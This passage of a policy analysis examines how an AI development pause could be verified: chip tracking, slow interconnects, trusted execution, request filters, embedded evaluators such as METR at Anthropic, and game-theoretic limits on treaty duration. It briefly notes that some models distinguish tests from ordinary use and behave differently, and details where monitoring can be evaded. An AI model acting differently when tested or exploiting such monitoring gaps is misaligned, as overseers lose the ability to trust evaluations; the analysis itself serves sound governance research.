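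The same chips can train a model or run it, so counting them doesn't show which they are doing. But many chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while a group running a finished model sends out mostly text, which is tiny by comparison. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another, but their link to the outside is only fast enough for text. Inspectors would need to visit the site but not see any code, so the owner of a withheld model could keep its weights and methods secret.

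A data centre could also keep a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the results matched, and the owner would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. A secure processor attached to each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the register.

All of these methods work best against pretraining. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is spent running the model on tasks. Scher and Thiergart warned that agreements might eventually also have to cover inference and the later stages of training.

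Identifying the model is harder still. Models of similar size need similar power and memory, so measurements from outside the chip give little indication of which one is running. One possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. It could confirm that the weights in daily use are the ones inspectors tested, without showing them to anyone. Even then, inspectors could misjudge what the model can do. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A list of approved models would therefore be a poor guide to their abilities unless it also covered the tools people connect to them.

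Suppose inspectors have confirmed that an approved model is running in a monitored data centre. The model spends the night making a program run faster. That program could be a bank's payment system or a lab's training code. The chips, the model and the electricity use would be the same in both cases, and so would much of the text the model reads and writes. Inspectors could tell the customer's job from the lab's research only if they knew what the program was for.

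AI companies already use software that filters requests by content to block forbidden uses. Anthropic had some way of recognising frontier AI development when it made Fable 5 less helpful to customers doing it. During a pause, inspectors would need a similar filter for Anthropic's own researchers. Scher thinks it would be slightly difficult for a company to add AI research to its list of forbidden uses, but very difficult to prove to outsiders that the filter covers all its inference.

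Inspectors may be able to monitor all use of a withheld model if its weights stay inside one closely monitored data centre with strong security, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. But the filter would still need a definition of forbidden research, and researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to. A project to make a model more honest might produce a training method that also makes it more capable.

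### How much can sixteen chips do?

MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a reasonable assumption is that it averages 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would then deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That is a fifth of the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training, so the cluster would need five years to reach it. (The draft's own estimate of two years fits chips that run at full speed.)

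Running a model takes far less computation. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per active parameter, meaning each of the weights it uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The 16 chips deliver about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so they could process at most

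5.5 × 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 billion tokens a day.

The real figure would be lower, because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and a very large model might not fit on them. If these limits cut the total to a tenth, the cluster would still process 270 million tokens a day, about as much text as 2,000 novels. Only part of this would be useful output, since an AI agent reads much more than it writes. Even so, a cluster that would take years to train even a modest model could run a sizeable number of agents every day.

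A threshold that makes sense for training therefore permits substantial inference. This hardly matters for an old chatbot, but it is serious if the model can find unknown flaws in web browsers, since a small unmonitored cluster might be enough for that work.

Some AI research also needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of that size in the world.

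However, researchers eventually need more chips to test whether an idea works at a large scale, and larger clusters are easier to notice. Inspectors could also require owners of monitored clusters to submit their training code, and reject any method unless it was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A secret research group might still discover a better algorithm, but could not use it in a large monitored training run without showing it to inspectors. This is a good check on using a withheld model to design its successor. It would not detect the use of a withheld model for espionage or financial trading, because neither leads to a training run that inspectors could examine.

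### Which methods could governments use now?

Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods in their report needed years of research before they could be used. They also argued that governments can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. The table combines their joint assessments with Scher's own.

| Method | What it can help to establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
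| Tracking chips, with site visits and cameras | Where the chips are | Could begin immediately if owners give access |
| Proof of location from the chip itself | Where the chips are | Needs chips with better protection against tampering |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips are not part of a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Rerunning a sample of declared jobs | What the chips have been doing | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
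| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chips have been doing | In 2024, less than two years of design and testing |
| Trusted execution environment | Which model is running | Early versions exist; they may not withstand a government's attack |
| Review of training code | That large runs use only approved methods | Needs research; covers only monitored chips |
| Filters on requests and answers | What the work is for | Companies use them; outsiders cannot confirm full coverage |
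| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Any of these things | Available now |

Today, the methods that can reveal what a withheld model is used for depend mainly on people. Scher recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers, with rewards modelled on those of the SEC, the American financial regulator. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An AI agreement could give inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

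Intelligence agencies would use intercepted messages, informants and records of chip rentals to watch the organisations most likely to cheat. American and Soviet arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards allowed each side to monitor the other in this way and forbade interference. But missile silos show up in satellite photographs, while the only visible sign of an AI research project may be a data centre, perhaps a small one.

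People are useful sources because secret projects have needed many of them, and a single defector revealed the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme. Scher puts the number of people who matter to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to interview. As models take over more of the research, though, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it. But inspectors could also benefit from automation, because constant surveillance of an AI agent raises far fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of an employee.

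Inspectors can also test a model every few months. If it has improved during a ban on training and research, somebody has probably broken the ban. This method works only if the owner hands over the right model. Some models can also now distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested. Repeated testing can't detect misuse of a model that stays the same.

A method can be worthwhile without catching every violation. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies only to research that the ban covers. A government could also use heavy monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

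### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had voluntarily started something similar by giving a team from METR access like an employee's. In September, Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

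*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms for the six-member team. Anthropic gives the team computers, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. It encourages employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team does not get customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, information about the internal structure of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the structural information because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident. The six are also kept apart from the rest of METR.

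METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic makes the final decision about what belongs in those categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had.

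Under these terms, if METR's staff discovered that Anthropic was using a withheld model for research it had promised to suspend, they could tell the company and then the public, but they would have no power to stop the research or switch off the model. During a pause, the threat of publication might be enough to deter this, because an accusation from inspectors inside the company could lead competitors to abandon the pause too. The threat would matter less to a company that had already decided to leave the pause.

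An evaluator working inside the company can still check private use much better than an outside tester can. By reading internal discussions, the evaluator can learn what researchers are doing with a model, which chip counts and power readings can't show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound because a test shortly before release comes too late to reveal anything about months of internal use.

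METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much difference access makes. 春夏冬 reports that METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms that let the company block publication. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. After reading the unpublished version, METR's reviewers concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version had led them to expect. In November, METR also disagreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

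The same work also shows how little outsiders may be able to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and took no payment. Anthropic redacted that assessment under terms that let it remove anything that was not public, a broader right than it has under the October terms. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

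On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report. The company refused. On December 4 White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated the company's concern about helping competitors, but accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy within a week. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

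If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them would undermine any attempt to slow it down. But a committee could read a confidential copy without the pages being published, and a government deciding whether to trust a pause needs more than a summary from an evaluator the company chose.

METR's independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't one, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which address part of the complaint by letting METR publish without Anthropic's approval. The rest still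 stands, because Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and can end the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess, and thinks that governments or a pooled fund should eventually pay them. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but a small evaluator with the same arrangement might hesitate to publish bad news. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when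 making decisions.

### What could work inside a classified facility?

An intelligence agency could hardly offer METR the terms that Anthropic did, because anyone who read the agency's requests to a model would learn whom it was spying on and which software flaws it knew about. So the argument that access can replace missing technology is weakest for military and intelligence sites, where governments are least willing to give access.

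A classified facility may already keep much of the evidence an inspector would want. Its staff often work in secured rooms without personal phones, and their computers record what they do. Scher proposes similar rooms and software for AI researchers during a halt. At an intelligence agency, the main difficulty would be deciding who may read the records.

The government's own watchdogs, such as an inspector general or cleared staff from a legislative committee, could read the logs and report whether the agency had used a withheld model outside its permitted purposes. Senior officials could also encourage employees to report misuse. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. These measures could reassure a country's own legislature, but a foreign rival would have little reason to believe a report by that country's officials.

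Foreign inspectors could check physical facts instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host cannot legally refuse. No member has ever used this right, so nobody knows how a government would respond to an inspection of one of its most secret buildings. At an AI site, inspectors could count the chips and confirm that the connections between them were too slow for a large training run, without reading any requests to the model. They would learn that the agency was probably not training a successor there, but they would not learn how it was using the model it already had.

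A filter that both governments had examined could go further by reading the requests inside the facility and reporting only whether any involved forbidden AI research. Scher and Thiergart discuss mutually trusted AI systems that could do such checks without revealing secrets, but say these systems depend on favourable developments in the technology. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the filter and that nothing bypassed it.

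Scher and Thiergart also suggest training the model to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A foreign government would also want proof that the agency had not altered the model since that training.

In a secret facility, a ban on AI research is easier to verify than a ban on espionage or cyberattacks. Important research usually leads to larger experiments and then to a big training run, and inspectors have some chance of noticing those. A spy agency that uses a withheld model to break into a foreign network needs few chips and doesn't need to train anything, so the victim may find out before inspectors do.

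## Does private use by the pausers weaken legitimacy and compliance?

Private use by the pausers would almost certainly make a pause look less fair. Whether it would also make other countries and companies break or leave the pause depends on how much they give up and what they get in return. Governments have often obeyed rules they resented, including the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a lead in AI can grow while a pause lasts, so a rival that accepts unequal terms at first may have good reason to reject them later.

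### Accepting a rule and obeying it

Legitimacy is whether people accept a rule-maker's right to decide, and compliance is whether the parties obey. People often obey a rule-maker whose decision they reject. In June, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported swift opposition to the White House's limits on new models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both did what the government wanted. Conversely, most drivers accept that a government may set speed limits, but many of them speed.

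The lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that governments are more likely to obey an international rule that nobody can enforce if they believe it was made and applied through a proper process. It helps if the rule is clear and if it is coherent, by which Franck meant that it treats like cases alike. A coherent rule can still treat parties differently if a general principle explains the difference. For example, a rule that lets only laboratories that pass a security inspection run the withheld models rests on such a principle, because a newcomer could pass the inspection. It would be harder to defend restricting use to laboratories that trained their models before June, since no newcomer could ever qualify.

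For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, even after he allowed for their fear of punishment. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won their case. Tyler relied on what people told him about fairly minor offences, so his results may not apply to governments. They probably apply better to employees of AI companies, who would need to follow the rules and report colleagues who didn't for a pause to work.

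Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments usually intend to keep their treaties, and that failures often come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or slow change at home. This suggests that a pause agreement that doesn't mention withheld models would lead to sincere disputes as well as cynical ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good mainly because governments sign treaties that require little of them. Treaties that require a real sacrifice give members more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. This objection is hard to dismiss for an AI pause, which would require a very large sacrifice. Goodwill and clear drafting would help, but the pause would also need strong enforcement.

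### What experiments show about reciprocity and hypocrisy

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer, but real players reject about half of the offers that give them less than a fifth of the sum. People will therefore sometimes give up money to refuse an unfair deal, though the sums in these experiments are usually small and the players don't have to answer to voters or generals.

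Surveys about climate treaties are a closer comparison for an AI pause. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported in 2014 that people in the United States and 25 other countries showed little support for cutting their own country's emissions only if others did. They were more willing to punish polluters with sanctions and public criticism, especially polluters that had broken a treaty. If the same is true of AI, the public might tolerate private use that a pause openly permits but want to punish the same use if the pause forbids it.

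Openness also matters in experiments on hypocrisy. Jillian Jordan and her colleagues found in 2017 that people judge someone who condemns a wrong and secretly commits it more harshly than someone who commits it without condemning it. This harsher judgment largely disappeared when the hypocrites admitted they sometimes did the same thing. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024) found that Americans' support for their government's criticism of another country fell when that country replied that the United States had done something similar, particularly if the American misconduct was recent.

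None of these experiments concerns AI, and public opinion is only one influence on whether a government leaves a treaty. Still, the experiments suggest that private use would do more damage if it were revealed by a leak, as Mythos Preview was in March, than if the pausers had announced it from the start.

### How Washington, Beijing and AI staff responded

On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public a few days earlier, soon after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," said Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University. He also thought a slowdown was impossible.

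Amodei's September essay got a warmer response from the industry. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent evaluators but was more sceptical overall. He wanted the benefits of AI to spread widely and said that this "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

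President Trump rejected the idea the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said the United States should stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*, quotes him as saying that the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress was divided and inactive, and that some of the president's allies considered the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

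The White House Accord two weeks later did not change the president's direction. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If his government later proposed a pause that let American agencies keep using withheld models, a Chinese negotiator could quote Trump's words about winning as evidence that safety was a pretext.

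Beijing already suspected this. Amodei had called for cooperation with China but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run Global Times also dismissed the essay.

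However, Chinese officials did not deny that AI is dangerous, and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework for governing AI that gives developing countries a prominent role. China's objection therefore seems to be partly about who would write the rules and who would stay ahead under them. China has also accepted some cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

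Britain, an American ally, also had reason to doubt that outsiders would have an equal role in checking frontier models. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. British officials would find it harder to trust a pause if companies could choose which governments examined their models.

In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", many AI employees called for a way to slow down before their chief executives did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, later resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. The employees who spoke to Mills in November feared executives would put profits first. Employees are the most likely to notice a violation of a pause. If they came to see the pause as a way to protect their employer's lead, some might report it or resign, and others might decide the rules weren't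 worth following.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, has made the best-known accusation of this kind against the AI companies. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks asked why the companies needed government permission to slow down.

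It is fair to question a company's motives when it asks the government to stop its competitors too. A company that believes its next model is dangerous can decline to train it, so a company that asks for more than that may be trying to protect its market. Anthropic can easily afford lawyers, evaluators and secure data centres, while a new company may not be able to. Anthropic would also keep its existing models, including those it has never released. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a competitor could reasonably read it as an admission that pacing would protect the leading companies' position.

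The companies have a good answer to Sacks's question. Any of them may slow down alone, but competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. A company that stops alone also gives up its lead without stopping anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed some of their own work without waiting for permission. OpenAI halted part of its research in the summer, before Sacks made his challenge. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, and delayed its next big training run. But a pause in release is the restraint most open to his suspicion, because the company can still use the models internally.

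Even rules written for good reasons can protect the companies that helped write them. Sacks's own preference also leaves private use alone. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he would rely on product liability instead of government approvals. Liability compensates people harmed by a product, but not a competitor that falls behind because a lab used its withheld model to build a better one. Anyone who opposes pauses for favouring incumbents therefore still has to explain what should happen to the incumbents' private models without a pause.

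### Partial restraint and the leaders' advantage

Supporters of a stricter pause often share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but, unlike him, want to stop more of what the leading companies do. They argue that a model too dangerous to release is also dangerous inside the company, so a ban on release deals with only part of the risk.

Critics of private use could also argue that the companies and agencies with access would get used to it and lobby to keep it, while everyone else would know less and less about what they were missing. The longer the arrangement lasted, the harder it would be to end. The smallpox laboratories have kept their virus decades past the first deadline for destroying it, even though it earns them no money.

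A total ban might be the fairest pause, but it might also be the least likely to begin, because the leaders have to agree to it. A government will be reluctant to give up its best tool for finding software flaws while it suspects that a rival has kept its own. Even MIRI, which wants to halt progress for decades if necessary, would let people keep running existing models.

### The case for safety research and defence

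The best argument for continued use is in Amodei's September essay. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails. If researchers had to switch off the models that misbehave in the most interesting ways, they would waste much of the time the pause gained them.

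Amodei separately argues in the November essay that AI may be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A country whose hospitals face attacks by a foreign model, for example, will want its own model to search hospital software for flaws. He also rejects a full stop to development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

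These arguments justify some uses much better than others. Researchers can study why a model lies without giving it to the company's product designers, and defenders can scan hospital software for flaws without letting a spy agency collect them. The argument from authoritarian rivals is the broadest, because it could justify almost any use that preserves a lead. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, so an exemption on those grounds would be very hard to defend as a neutral rule.

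### Gan's model: less time to respond each month

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled how long a pause between two AI powers could last. One country leads and the other follows about six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

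In the simplest version, if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because the help from diffusion fades on the way. In Gan's full simulation, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

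If both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly resumes research, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to do so. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins later moves faster. After both countries have complied for a year, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though the visible gap between their models stays the same throughout.

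Monitoring has to deter the follower from trying to cheat. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both obey, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than obeying once *p* reaches about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the same chance of catching a violation in time, so monitoring takes more resources. If monitoring lowers each country's payoff by more than 1.5, the difference between both obeying and both racing, neither country will fund it.

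| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What cooperation pays after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24. Gan puts the date at month 18.9. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the date is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The result also assumes a planned three-year pause, a leader that can restart immediately after discovering a violation, and a follower that always takes 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

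Small changes in the assumptions can shift the date considerably. If restarting takes two months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If the two countries have equal computing power but the follower is still six months behind, they can't reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost either. Gan also finds that both countries could still end up racing even when cooperation would work. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months, since more computing power during a pause speeds up any secret programme.

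Gan's model does not include private use by a paused leader. When both countries obey the pause, they stop capability research and any adoption of AI that makes them more capable, and their shares of strategic control stay fixed. A leader that used a withheld system to design that system's successor would count as cheating. The model leaves out any benefit from using the system for trade or espionage.

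A simple extension of Gan's model suggests how much private use could matter. If the leader's private use reduces what the follower gets from cooperation, and Gan's other numbers stay the same, the follower is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. With a loss of 0.1, cooperation ends between months 11 and 12 instead of at month 18.9. With a loss of 0.2, it ends at about month 4. With a loss of 0.25, a tenth of what cooperation was worth to the follower, the agreement can't start. The exact figures depend on Gan's made-up inputs, but they show that a modest private advantage can end an agreement when monitoring already uses up most of the gains.

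Private use for AI research would also affect how quickly each side could cheat. It would widen the gap between leader and follower, so the follower would need longer to catch up in secret, which would reassure the leader. But with better methods ready, the leader could break out faster, leaving the follower less time to respond. In one variant, Gan assumes that the leader's growing computing power shortens the follower's time to respond, and cooperation ends at month 12.4.

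Gan's simulations also give some support to continued use for safety research. When only the leader pauses, for 12 months, the probability of a global catastrophe is 29% if it moves its research computing power into safety, but 71% if all its computing power goes to customers. Under racing, the probability is 80%. A rule like the one Lifland and colleagues consider, which would leave a lab no chips to run models for itself, could therefore leave the risk much higher if it had no exception for safety work. These percentages depend on a very pessimistic starting assumption, and the simulated safety research does not become more productive with a stronger model. The results therefore support letting labs use chips for safety more strongly than they support letting labs use their best withheld models.

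If both countries do the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation in Gan's main example lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. An exemption for safety research can therefore make a pause last longer, provided the follower does the research too.

### When would a rival stay?

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival gains 10 from joint restraint, mainly because a catastrophe becomes less likely. It loses 4 in forgone progress and 1 to monitoring, which leaves 5. Outside the agreement it would get 2. The leader's private use then reduces the rival's 5 through lost sales, weaker security or a growing gap in research.

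| Terms | Rival's net gain inside | Rival's gain outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private use | 5 | 2 | Stays |
| Private use costs the rival 2 | 3 | 2 | Stays |
| Private use costs the rival 4 | 1 | 2 | Leaves |
| Private use costs 4, but the rival gets access worth 2 | 3 | 2 | Stays |
| Private use costs 4, and sanctions reduce the gain outside to 0 | 1 | 0 | Stays under pressure |

The rival stays as long as it loses less than 3 from private use. At a loss of 2 it may obey even though it thinks the terms are unfair, while at a loss of 4 it leaves even if it fully accepts the leader's right to make the rules.

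A rival may leave the agreement because the harm from private use grows, or because it can't see how small the harm is. If private use harms the rival by 1 in the first year and by 1 more each year after that, the rival does better in the agreement for two years, is indifferent in the third, and leaves in the fourth. Now suppose the true harm is 2, but the rival can't see how the leader uses its model and thinks 6 is equally likely. It expects a harm of 4 and leaves an agreement that would have been good for it, even though the leader was restraining itself.

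The arithmetic also leaves out resentment. Ultimatum game experiments suggest that some rivals would refuse a net gain of 3 if they thought the leader was taking far more. Governments may be more calculating than people in a laboratory, but their leaders have to defend a treaty at home, which is hard when their country gains little from it.

### When states have accepted unequal terms

Governments have accepted unequal agreements in exchange for other benefits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home. The treaty limited the fleets until the end of 1936, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in 1934.

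The United States had also used a private advantage to get that ratio. During the negotiations, its codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for less than it was demanding. Herbert Yardley, who had led the codebreakers, revealed this in a 1931 book that caused an uproar in Japan. The revelation was probably a minor reason for Japan's withdrawal, compared with the rise of the military and the invasion of Manchuria. But a government could use a withheld model similarly while negotiating a pause, and the other side might find out years later.

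The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined compensation with time limits. It gave developing countries ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The richest countries later needed an exemption too. They had agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses that the members approved in advance. In the first year, the United States obtained permission for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Other governments complained, but American farmers had to justify their requests repeatedly, and the allowance had nearly vanished by 2016. The exemption shrank because the members had to approve each extension, whereas the smallpox laboratories could keep their virus until the members agreed to destroy it.

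Reciprocal inspection helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on unequal cuts. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. In its June post, Anthropic named agreements on such missiles as a loose model for an AI slowdown, according to Scientific American. The comparison is somewhat inconvenient for the company because neither superpower kept any land-based missiles of the banned ranges.

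Pressure has also worked, at least for a while. Taiwan promised the United States in 1976 that it would stop work on extracting plutonium, but it secretly resumed. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, and the United States forced the programme to close. Taiwan gave way because it depended on American protection, but it had kept its earlier promise only as long as its leaders thought the promise served them. The United States could probably put similar pressure on a small ally or an American company during an AI pause. Neither the United States nor China could easily do this to the other, so a pause between them would have to offer the country that is behind enough to make it want to stay in.

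## Which rules would limit private use, and what would they cost?

Most of the proposed rules restrict only one private use, AI research, and leave a lab or an army free to use a withheld model for everything else. They are also much easier to impose on companies than on governments. A waiting period would be the least burdensome to adopt. Limits on a lab's computing power would do more to limit private use but would be far more burdensome. Locking a model away would stop every use, including those that make people safer.

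### Amodei's waiting period

In his November 30 essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This requirement would therefore cover models that companies never sell.

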